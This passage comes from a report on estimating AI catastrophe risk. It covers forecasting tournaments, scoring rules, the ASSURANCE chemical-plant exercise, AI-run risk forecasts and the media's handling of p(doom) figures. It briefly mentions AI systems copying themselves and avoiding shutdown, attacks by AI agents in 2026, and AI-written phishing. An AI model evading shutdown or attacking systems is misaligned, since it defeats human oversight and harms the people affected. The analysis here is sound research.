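For the AI of 2026, the arguments that the trial understated uplift seem stronger, mainly because the models' mistakes explain part of the poor result and newer models no longer make some of them. The arguments that the trial overstated an attacker's chance of success apply regardless of the AI model used. A modeller can accept both sets of arguments by raising the assumed uplift and lowering the baseline it multiplies. A future trial could address part of the dispute by comparing novices thoroughly trained in using AI with novices who have the same AI models but no such training.

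## Short-term accuracy and long-term risk in the 2022 forecasting tournament

Most of the risk models described so far depend on experts' probabilities, and nobody can score an expert on a catastrophe that has not happened. One possible substitute is to score the same people on questions that will be answered sooner, then give more weight to those who do well. The largest test of this idea is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, for which the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people. Roughly half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, biology, nuclear weapons, climate or general long-run risk. The tournament's 172 questions ranged from events two or three years away to human extinction by 2100.

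### Four months of argument

Ezra Karger, a research director at the institute, explains the design in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters and experts then worked in separate teams. Next, the organisers merged these into mixed teams, and finally each team read other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage, and they wrote about five million words to explain them.

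The institute set money aside to reward accurate forecasts in 2024 and 2030. A prize due in 2100 would be too distant to motivate participants, so for the long-run questions it rewarded them for predicting what other experts and superforecasters would answer. Scoring these predictions can show how well participants understand each other's views, but not who is right about 2100.

At the start of the tournament, AI experts put the risk of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and superforecasters put it at 0.5%. By the end, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. The gap had about halved in percentage points, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger doubts that argument alone moved the experts, because AI safety was attracting more attention in the news at the time.

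Both groups put the probability of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids at about 0.004%, so the experts weren't simply more pessimistic about everything. Geological and astronomical records provide a base rate for natural risks, but no such record exists for AI.

### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, and the institute scored the forecasts in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four questions about AI progress. Three concerned the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). The fourth concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, where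 AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more, but overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. In all these cases the experts expected faster technological change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate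 for AI but less accurate for climate technology. Their better AI forecasts may therefore partly reflect a general expectation of rapid change, as well as knowledge of AI.

The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Individual participants did no better than two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change algorithm, but none that they beat the trend algorithm.

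This suggests that a median is safer to use than any one expert's estimate. But a median doesn't correct an error that most of the panel shares, as happened with the olympiad forecasts. The algorithms can't replace the panel either, because extinction has no past trend to extend, and an algorithm that assumes no change will predict survival every year and be right until extinction happens.

### Why scores barely separate 0.1% from 1%

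The tournament rewarded accuracy with a proper scoring rule, meaning one under which people expect the best score by reporting what they really believe. A common example is the Brier score:

(p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. On the olympiad gold question, the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% scores (0.023 − 1)², or 0.955, and the experts' 8.6% scores 0.835. Both scores are poor, but the difference of 0.12 is large enough to affect an average over 38 questions.

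For a rare event, the scores look like this:

| Forecast | Score if the event does not happen | Score if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.980 |

If the event doesn't happen, the forecaster who gave 0.1% gains a lead of about 0.0001. The gap between the two groups on the olympiad question alone was 1,200 times as large. If the event does happen, the forecaster who gave 1% gains 0.018, enough to offset the losses from about 180 earlier questions on which the event didn't happen. The ranking of the two forecasters therefore depends almost entirely on whether a rare event occurs during the test. Many of the tournament's resolved questions were about unlikely events that did not occur, so they had little effect on anyone's ranking.

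A different scoring rule would not solve this. The logarithmic score, −ln(probability given to what happened), penalizes a confident mistake far more heavily. But the difference between two forecasters' logarithmic scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so clearly separating a 0.1% forecast from a 1% forecast would still take about 330 quiet years, as in the blackout example.

Forecasts of low probabilities would be easier to test with a larger number of rare events. If forecasters gave a 0.1% chance to each of 1,000 unrelated events, we would expect one to happen if they were right and ten if the true chance was 1%. Karger proposes testing people on rare events with known rates, such as deaths from lightning or bee stings, to find out which way of asking produces the most accurate answers.

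Estimates of extinction risk clearly depend on how the question is asked. When the institute surveyed members of the public, their median estimate of the risk of AI-caused extinction was 2%. It fell to one in 30 million after they saw a list of rare events with their true probabilities. Some of them seem to have picked the lowest number on the list, so the second estimate isn't obviously better. Experts and superforecasters had not taken the same test when Karger described it in 2024. A method that works for lightning, which kills people at a fairly steady rate, might still fail for an event with no base rate.

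### Accuracy and beliefs about risk

The institute then compared participants' short-term accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The more accurate forecasters did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of AI risk than the others.

That is a real disappointment for anyone who hoped to choose between 3% and 0.38% on the strength of a track record. It doesn't show that forecasting skill is irrelevant to long-term risk, partly because 38 questions measure skill poorly. If r is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting skill instead of luck, then:

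observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √r

If the true correlation between skill and risk estimates is 0.3, and a quarter of the variation in scores reflects skill, the observed correlation will be around 0.15. With 169 people, chance can produce a correlation of that size in either direction, so the study could have missed a moderate link, though probably not a strong one.

The 38 questions also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because some of the outcomes were related. Faster progress in AI largely decided all four outcomes in the AI table, so someone who correctly predicted that progress did well on all four. Most participants were also good forecasters, and luck determines more of the ranking when everyone is fairly skilled. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about level with the bottom 3% of the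 tournament.

The most serious difficulty is that the short-term questions may have little to do with the long-term ones, and adding more questions of the same kind would not fix this. Karger's team compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried and found that their median short-term forecasts hardly differed, so no outcome could have favoured either group much. Karger predicted "a muddy picture" for this reason in September 2024, before the forecasts were scored.

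People may have agreed about 2024 and disagreed about 2100 for at least two reasons. Karger suggests that an exponential curve looks almost flat near its start, so both sides can expect similar results for a few years. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest instead that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. They found that strong proponents of AI risk made extreme forecasts only at long range, and overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. An exponential curve doesn't easily explain that overestimate. But people can misjudge their opponents and still be right about AI, so these findings are evidence about how people reason, not about the size of the risk.

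### Choosing questions that divide the camps

An indicator is better when the rival models disagree about it. If one model gives an outcome an 80% chance by 2030 and another gives it 20%, the odds in favour of the first model quadruple if it happens. If both give it 80%, the odds stay the same, however dramatic the outcome.

The outcome of a short-term question must also bear on the risk of catastrophe. The institute's data files for a later study, *adversarial-collab*, include forecasts from a sceptic with the alias Eve, who put the risk of AI-caused extinction at 3%. One question asked whether, before 2030, AI would play a part in at least half of the ten costliest cyberattacks and a cyberattack would kill or injure at least 100 people. Eve gave this a 15% chance, but her estimate of extinction would stay at 3% if it happened, so for her the question has no value as an indicator. The question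 may also be hard to resolve, since records of cyberattacks often omit AI's role.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran that study in April and May 2023 to look for better indicators. The participants were 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and members of the effective altruism movement had recommended the concerned participants, so neither group represents experts in general. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

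The groups estimated the probability that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Participants proposed yes-or-no questions that would mostly be answered by 2030, estimated the probability of a yes to each, and stated how a yes or a no would change their risk estimate.

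One of the strongest questions was whether METR or a similar body would conclude that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave a "yes" about a 1% chance, but said it would raise their risk estimate from about 0.1% to 1%. In the next table, the sceptic's figures are based on those answers. The concerned person's figures are invented and assume that "yes" and "no" are equally likely.

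| | Before | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned person's risk estimate | 20% | 28% | 12% |
| Sceptic's risk estimate | 0.12% | 1% | 0.11% |
| Gap in percentage points | 19.9 | 27 | 11.9 |
| Ratio | 167 | 28 | 108 |

A "yes" would raise both people's risk estimates, bringing them much closer as a ratio but further apart in percentage points. A "no" would narrow the gap, mostly because the concerned person's estimate would fall.

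To calculate how much a question should narrow the gap on average, the analyst weights each of the two later gaps by the chance of the answer that would produce it. Each person's present estimate is the average of their two later estimates, weighted by the probability they give each answer. If both people gave "yes" the same probability, the average later gap at that probability would therefore equal the starting gap, provided neither person's estimate overtook the other's. So a question can be expected to bring the two sides together only if they disagree about how likely a "yes" is.

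### What the 2030 questions could settle

The best of these questions was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities are often debated, but they were weaker indicators. The concerned group's best questions were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways.

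Faster progress in AI would only partly settle the disagreement, because both groups already thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. If a sceptic's 0.12% risk estimate depends entirely on such AI, becoming certain that it will arrive by 2100 raises the estimate only to 0.13%. An early arrival would matter more, since it leaves more years in which something can go wrong. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Over the next thousand years, the concerned group put the probability of severe harm from AI, more broadly defined, at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%.

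Several questions together might resolve more of the disagreement than a single question. If ten independent questions each closed 5% of the remaining gap, together they would close about 40% of the original gap. But the answers probably depend on one another, and 30 yes-or-no questions have about a billion possible combinations of answers, so participants considered only one question at a time.

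The estimates also depend on people knowing how they will react to news, and Karger had seen no good data on whether they do. The biology forecasts give some reason for doubt, since the median risk estimate did not rise after AI matched the virologists. Those biology estimates came from two different panels, but in 2030 the institute can ask the same 22 people again and compare their new estimates with the ones they predicted they would give.

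No results from the 22-person study's questions appear to have been published yet. The attacks on outside systems by AI agents in 2026 are closer than anything the sceptics had seen in 2023 to the real-world demonstrations they said would change their views. But the METR question requires more than breaking into a company's computers.

The original tournament also has questions due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts' forecast by nine to one, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters' by only 1.09 to one. Either answer would test the groups' beliefs about the speed of AI progress, but a modeller could learn about extinction from it only by assuming how that speed and extinction are connected.

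## Independent estimates of the same risk compared

Separate teams can estimate the same risk and compare their answers even when no outcome can show which estimate is right. If the answers are far apart, at least some teams must be badly wrong, but close answers may all be right or may all reflect the same mistake. A European project on chemical safety is an unusually clean example because every team studied the same plant from the same documents.

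### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

Between 1988 and 1990, 11 European teams took part in an exercise that compared their risk analyses. Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou (2000), in *ASSURANCE*, report that the results differed greatly and that the organisers could not trace the causes in enough detail. To find them, the European Commission part-funded a second exercise, ASSURANCE, which ran from 1998 to 2001.

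*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes how seven teams from six countries analysed a real site that stores ammonia for a fertiliser factory. The site had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes, ten small pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and terminals for ships and trucks. The teams visited once and could question the staff. Each team then used its own methods to analyse the accidents it had identified and 11 that every team had to assess. Six teams estimated how often each accident would happen, while the seventh counted how many independent failures it would take to cause each one.

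The table shows the range of the six teams' estimates for some of the shared accidents. The last column gives the ratio after a second round, in which the organisers fixed basic facts such as the length of each pipe.

| Accident | Lowest estimate (per year) | Highest estimate (per year) | Ratio | Ratio in second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-inch pipe breaks | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 2,500 | 20,000 | 6 |
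| Truck loading arm fails | 1 in 6.7 million | 1 in 270 | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Ship loading arm fails | 1 in 240,000 | 1 in 170 | 1,400 | 600 |
| Refrigerated tank ruptures | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million | 100 | 50 |
| Pressurised tank ruptures | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 77,000 | 26 | 33 |
| Truck's tank ruptures | 1 in 670 million | 1 in 4.3 million | 150 | 3,100 |

Some of the differences between the teams' estimates had mundane causes. One team assumed the ten-inch pipe was in use for 20 hours a year, while others assumed it was in use all year. The length of pipe the teams considered ranged from 10 to 900 metres. Teams also took different failure rates from the same reference work, and some left out valves and pumps.

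Across all 11 accidents, the median ratio between the highest and lowest estimates fell from about 150 to about 44 in the second round. The remaining disagreement came largely from judgement. For the truck loading arm, one team split the failure into four causes but could find data for only one. It guessed the other three, and those guesses made up most of the total. Without that team, the ratio would have been 40 instead of 14,000. The ratio for the truck's tank grew because another team's estimate rose about 600-fold, a rise Lauridsen and colleagues don't explain.

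The teams disagreed about consequences too. Their estimates of how far from a ruptured ship's tank the gas would still be concentrated enough to kill 1% of people ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres. Little was known about ammonia spilled on water, and the teams' figures for the share that evaporates ranged from 8% to 60%. They also interpreted "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank differently. Some assumed that the whole contents escape at once, others that the outer concrete wall still holds the liquid, and one that 40% of the roof breaks. Lauridsen and colleagues rated the definition of the scenario as the most important source of uncertainty.

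How much this matters depends on the decision. A Dutch planner would keep homes out of the area where a new plant adds more than a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death. Five teams produced comparable maps of this area, with average radii from 820 to 1,676 metres, so the planner would face a twofold disagreement. The teams also estimated how many people would die in an accident expected once in 100,000 years. Their answers ran from 20 to 2,000, but the Dutch limit was 10, so every team that calculated this risk found it too high. (The organisers had placed an unrealistically large population near the plant.)

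Lauridsen and colleagues found good agreement on rankings among the six teams that used probabilities. Four of them ranked the ship loading arm as the most likely to fail, and the summary lists the truck's tank as the least likely accident for all six. But this agreement weakened in the second round, when two of the six no longer ranked the truck's tank last. The seventh team counted failures without asking how likely each one was. It put the truck's tank among the most likely accidents and the ship loading arm among the least likely, nearly the reverse of the others' ranking.

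All this disagreement was about pipes and tanks, for which engineers have decades of failure data. Lauridsen and colleagues also cite an earlier exercise in which each team's stated error range was much narrower than the spread between teams. So one team's error range is a poor guide to how far another competent team's estimate might be from its own.

### Four AI models and a panel of experts

Estimates of AI catastrophe are not based on such data, yet some are much closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook, a website that publishes AI models' estimates of catastrophic risks. At its launch in September, it used four of the highest-scoring models on a general index of AI ability: GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Each model chooses its own web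 searches, reads the results and submits probabilities with a short explanation. The institute repeats this every week and publishes the median.

The main question is whether AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. In May and June 2026, the institute had asked its standing panel of human experts a similar question.

| Deadline | AI-caused: AI models | AI-caused: experts | Any cause: AI models | Any cause: experts |
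|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% | not given |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% | 10% |

Nearly all the disagreement is about AI. Subtracting the AI-caused figures for 2050 from the totals leaves 2.5% for the AI models and 2.2% for the experts. (This is rough, because medians don't subtract exactly.)

The four models' own estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median of four forecasts is the average of the middle two, so the other two estimates must both be between 4.5% and 7.5%. Three of the estimates are therefore roughly similar, and Opus 5's is well below them.

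Another survey's figures can't be compared directly with those of either group because, as with the ruptured tank, the same word described very different events. Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, consulted 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. According to MIT's summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. These estimates seem to contradict both groups, but a million deaths or a $100 billion loss was enough to count as catastrophic, whereas 10% of the world's population is more than 800 million people.

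The institute bases its case for trusting the AI models on their forecasting record. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, it reported in July 2026 that the best models had probably caught up with elite human forecasters on ForecastBench, its own test. According to Epoch AI, the test takes some questions from prediction markets and generates others from databases, such as those on share prices and armed conflict.

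Good Judgment, a company that sells human superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human scores date from a single round in 2024, and that the institute itself acknowledges that the statistical method linking them to today's AI scores becomes less reliable with time. The company has an interest in the answer, but its objection is reasonable.

Even true parity would only weakly support the 2050 figures. Accuracy on questions that resolve soon gives little reason to trust a forecaster who says 1% over one who says 0.1%, and in the institute's 2022 tournament it was almost unrelated to people's estimates of long-term risk. The institute says only that the record gives "some basis" for thinking AI forecasting may now be the best available. Its project page, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), presents the method as a supplement to asking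 people.

The models also predict AI capability six months ahead. Their median forecast for the top score on the ability index on 10 March 2027 was 176, which the institute will soon be able to check. The estimated risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high under the assumption that progress would be faster than each model forecast, but the March score can't test that factor.

### What agreement is worth

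*Benchmark risk analysis models*, a Dutch study, compared five sets of risk-analysis tools. Most results were within a factor of ten of each other. There were few differences for events covered by the standard Dutch handbooks, and larger ones where the method was less settled. Some of the agreement therefore came from following the same handbooks, and any error in them would have affected everyone who did so.

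A formula shows how much such shared errors matter. Let σ² be the variance of one estimator's error, n the number of estimators, and ρ the share of the variance that they have in common. The variance of their average is then:

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

Averaging four estimates cuts the error variance to 25% of a single estimate's if their errors are independent (correlation ρ = 0), but only to 62.5% if they share half their error variance (ρ = 0.5).

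Suppose one estimator is typically wrong by a factor of ten, and we average the estimates on a logarithmic scale.

| Number of estimators | Typical error if independent | Typical error if half the variance is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 10 times |
| 4 | 3.2 times | 6.2 times |
| 16 | 1.8 times | 5.4 times |
| 100 | 1.3 times | 5.1 times |

The typical error in the last column never falls below a factor of 5.1, however many estimators we add. A hundred such estimators together are about as accurate as two independent ones.

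A shared error moves all the estimates in the same direction and leaves the distances between them unchanged, so comparing the estimates doesn't reveal it. An analyst who used those distances to judge the accuracy of the four-person average would expect a typical error of a factor of about 2.3, when the actual factor is 6.2.

AI models may share errors for several reasons. They learn from much the same text, and the four in the Outlook come from only two companies. They can also search the web, where they may find the same published estimates, including those of the institute's own expert panel. If so, some of their agreement with the experts is not independent. But models from the same developer can still disagree. Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 both come from Anthropic, and their estimates for 2050 differ at least threefold.

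Researchers could estimate ρ by checking whether the models tend to be wrong about the same questions on the forecasting test. But the estimate might not apply to forecasts for 2050. Forecasts of an AI catastrophe depend on a few well-known arguments rather than the plentiful data available for share prices, so their shared errors are probably larger.

Human experts who read each other's answers face a similar problem. Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see their peers' reasoning and revise. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* explains that this limits the pressure to conform. One persuasive but mistaken argument can still move everybody, though. However, discussion can also expose misunderstandings, like the one about the ten-inch pipe. Organisers can provide both independent estimates and ones informed by discussion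 by publishing the answers from before and after it.

Further estimates would add more if they came from people with different information. For example, Carpenter wants to involve insurance underwriters, who know how losses spread through an economy, though they may know little about AI.

Asking AI systems about the danger from AI is circular, which would matter most if training had made them all understate that danger, because averaging can't reduce an error that every model shares. The Outlook gives some evidence against this bias, because the AI models gave roughly the same figure as the experts for other catastrophes but three times the experts' figure for AI. The higher figure isn't necessarily right, though. Jackson and colleagues point out that such estimates reflect whatever the models' training contained, and a model trained on many alarming essays about AI could overstate the danger.

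### Attack chains and a Bayesian network

The estimators discussed so far tried to answer the same question, but models of AI-enabled cyberattacks don't yet make that possible. SaferAI multiplies the probabilities of successive steps in an attack and ends with a yearly loss in dollars. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* instead proposes a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which variables influence which. Each variable has several possible states and a table giving the probability of each state for every combination of states of the variables that influence it.

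In an invented example, half of all phishing emails come from attackers with a strong AI system. Their emails get past the company's filter 80% of the time, and employees open 50% of those that get through, so 40% succeed. For the other attackers, the figures are 20% and 10%, so 2% succeed. The network averages the two results and gives 21%. A modeller who averaged each step separately and then multiplied would get only 15% (50% × 30%), because this method ignores that the same attackers do better at both steps.

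An attack chain can also reach 21% if the experts realise that employees open 42% of the emails that get through. The two structures can therefore represent the same facts, but experts have to answer different questions for each. In a network, the number of questions grows quickly. A variable that depends on five others, each with four states, needs probabilities for 1,024 combinations of their states.

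Nobody can compare the two proposals' results yet, because the network is only an illustration. Its outputs are probabilities rather than sums in dollars. The phishing example ends with the probability that an employee opens a malicious email, and a full version might give the probability that the overall risk is "low", "medium", "high" or "intolerable".

Comparing a single step would be easier, but the modellers would still have to agree on what they are counting. *Toward Risk Thresholds* cites an experiment in which people clicked on 54% of emails from an automated AI system, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing, a 4.5-fold increase per email. If an attacker writes to ten employees and needs only one of them to click, the chance of success rises from 72% to almost 100%, assuming their decisions are independent. That is only a 1.4-fold increase. Two teams using the same data could therefore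 report uplifts of 4.5 and 1.4 for this step.

ASSURANCE suggests a better procedure, in which the teams would agree on one scenario and one final quantity, such as the yearly number of small firms that lose money to phishing. Each team would estimate that quantity with its own model structure, then repeat the calculation with common inputs. Any remaining gap between the estimates would come mainly from differences in model structure.

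### Averaging the models

If several models give different answers, a modeller can average them. Jackson and colleagues favour keeping several models and recommend looking to weather forecasting, where Bayesian model averaging produces well-calibrated probabilities. The combined probability is:

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the models' probabilities, and the weights w₁, w₂ and so on add up to 1. Each model's weight depends on how well it has predicted past outcomes.

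Suppose one weather model gives a 30% chance of rain every day and another gives 60%. They start with equal weights, and it rains on 17 of the next 30 days. Those outcomes are about 90 times as likely under the 60% model, so its weight rises to 99%.

Years without a catastrophe hardly change the weights. If the 0.1% and 1% blackout models start with equal weights, five years without a blackout lower their average only from 0.55% to 0.54%, still above the threshold of 0.5%. But a modeller who initially gave the lower model a weight of 60% would have started with an average of 0.46%, below the threshold. The outcome therefore depends almost entirely on the modeller's initial opinion of the models.

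Averaging is still a fair way to report that experts disagree, as long as the separate estimates appear next to the average. It doesn't produce the calibration that weather forecasters achieve by checking their forecasts against daily outcomes.

### Same ranking, different numbers

Jackson and colleagues argue that agreement between models on which defence is best may matter more for decisions than absolute accuracy. That is right for the grid operator in the blackout example, as long as the defences cost the same.

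But agreement supports an estimate only if the models could have disagreed. The six ASSURANCE teams that largely agreed on rankings all used probabilities, and the team that used a different method contradicted them. Similarly, if every model of terrorism assumes that attackers never change their plans, all the models may rank blocking one route of attack above a treatment that would save more lives.

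When defences differ in price, even a correct ranking may not be enough to choose between them. Suppose an organisation can buy only one of two defences, and two teams agree that defence A prevents 50% of losses and costs $20 million a year, while defence B prevents 30% and costs $5 million.

| Expected yearly loss without a defence | Net benefit of A | Net benefit of B |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $5 million | $10 million |
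| $500 million | $230 million | $145 million |

Both teams rank A as the more effective defence, but a team that expects losses of $50 million should buy B, and one that expects losses of $500 million should buy A.

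## How untested probabilities gain authority

The estimates examined so far came from models, surveys or tournaments whose methods others could criticise, but one of the most widely quoted probabilities of 2026 came from a social media post. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied that Coxon was right: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

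Hubinger also called the risk from existing AI models low. According to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), he did not spell out how AI might kill everyone. His post gave an event, a deadline and a lower limit on the probability, but no scenario, probability model or upper limit.

### What the news did to the number

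CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) stayed close to the post, but other reports changed it. Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (2026) reprinted Hubinger's words in full but left "more than" out of the headline. The subheading of The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) changed "the next decade" to "the decade", which readers could take to end in 2030. Chen's *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (2026) combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's deadline in the headline and credited both to Coxon.

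Some of the wording also made a belief sound like a finding. McGreevy (2026), in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, attributed the figure to a researcher, but Fox Business titled the web page "Senior Anthropic official admits AI extinction risk is greater than 10 percent". According to the subtitle of Winnerman's *Welcome to the P(Doom) Economy* (2026), AI's builders "have already calculated the odds", though Hubinger had described no calculation. Even a critic, Shendruk (2026), misstated the figure in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calling it a chance of destruction "by 2030" after quoting the post correctly.

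If the risk is the same every year, the change of date more than doubles the implied annual risk. A 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year, or 4.4% by the end of 2030, while a 10% chance by the end of 2030 is about 2.4% a year. If the risk grows as AI improves, which is what worries Hubinger, even less of the ten-year risk falls before the end of 2030.

Lists of such estimates also often mix different events. Shendruk defines "p(doom)" as the probability that AI causes human extinction, and her table gives 10–25% for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) describes the same range as Amodei's estimate of a "catastrophic outcome", which might leave most people alive. Scribner also reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton puts the number at 10–20%, and that Hinton told CNN anyone who gives such estimates is "really just making a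 wild guess". That caveat is more informative than the range, and a list that prints only the range omits it.

It is hard to tell how much the number influenced policy. Maxwell cites a BBC report that Coxon's and Hubinger's comments prompted calls for more regulation, including one from the British politician Darren Jones for an international treaty. But according to *P(doom)* (Ronacher, 2026), Amodei called for slower AI development in the same week, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed with him.

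### A percentage or a word

Most percentages people come across, such as the chance of rain or the odds of surviving an operation, come from a known procedure. In *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, Valentine (2026) argues that listeners therefore assume an expert's percentage does too. If a financial adviser told you your savings had a 0.05% chance of being wiped out and later admitted to guessing, you would feel misled even if the guess was sincere. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) wants AI researchers to explain the dangers without a number, because no field has a record of predicting extinctions by AI.

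People usually defend untested probabilities by arguing that a vague word expresses the same judgement less clearly. In *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (Astral Codex Ten), Scott Alexander imagines experts who conclude that a crewed Mars landing by 2050 is "unlikely". Space agencies would plan differently for 5% and 25%, so they would have to ask what the experts meant. Alexander also argues that a probability isn't supposed to show how much evidence is behind it. For example, we give heads a 50% chance both when we know a coin is fair and when we know it is biased but don't know towards which side.

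A bare percentage misleads people because it omits the evidence behind the estimate, which affects how far the estimate should move when new evidence arrives. Suppose one coin is fair and another lands on its favoured side 90% of the time, with either side equally likely to be the favoured one. Both coins have a 50% chance of heads on the first toss. After one head, the chance of another is still 50% for the fair coin but 82% for the biased one. A forecaster who says "10%" would tell readers much more by adding what evidence would change it to 5% or 20%.

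*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) recommends stating risks as numerical probabilities. Hickman, who works for the forecasting platform Metaculus, cites a test in which 23 NATO officers interpreted common phrases for likelihood differently. But people also interpret numbers differently. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, which bewildered experts.

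One advantage of numbers is that other people can check them against each other, as one of Hickman's own examples shows by accident. An imagined sceptic puts the risk of extinction at one in a million, but would raise that estimate to one in 1,000 if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance. These three figures can't all be right, because a 1% chance of a one-in-1,000 risk already contributes one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's total. Nobody could have found the contradiction if the sceptic had said "negligible", "more worried" and "unlikely" instead.

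### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor made the most detailed case against using these numbers two years before Hubinger's post, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They accept forecasting as research but not as a basis for government decisions. They argue that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject, so anyone who cites a probability to support a restriction must be able to justify that probability. They see three ways to do so and think all three fail for extinction by AI.

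One way to estimate a probability is to count past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form a reference class. Forecasters have proposed animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as reference classes for AI, but we can't learn from either whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. This objection is convincing for estimates of the whole path to extinction, but weaker for individual steps that have records of their own. Reactor engineers had records for pumps and valves but not for meltdowns, and modellers of a power-grid attack have records for break-ins to office networks. Far fewer of the steps to loss of control have such records.

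Forecasters can also calculate a risk from a theory. Astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to the frequency of large ones, and data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would ruin harvests worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable theory of technological progress and politics. They are right, but a partial theory can still be useful. The reactor study's event trees, for example, helped identify the main sources of danger. Researchers have not yet agreed on an event tree for loss of control over AI.

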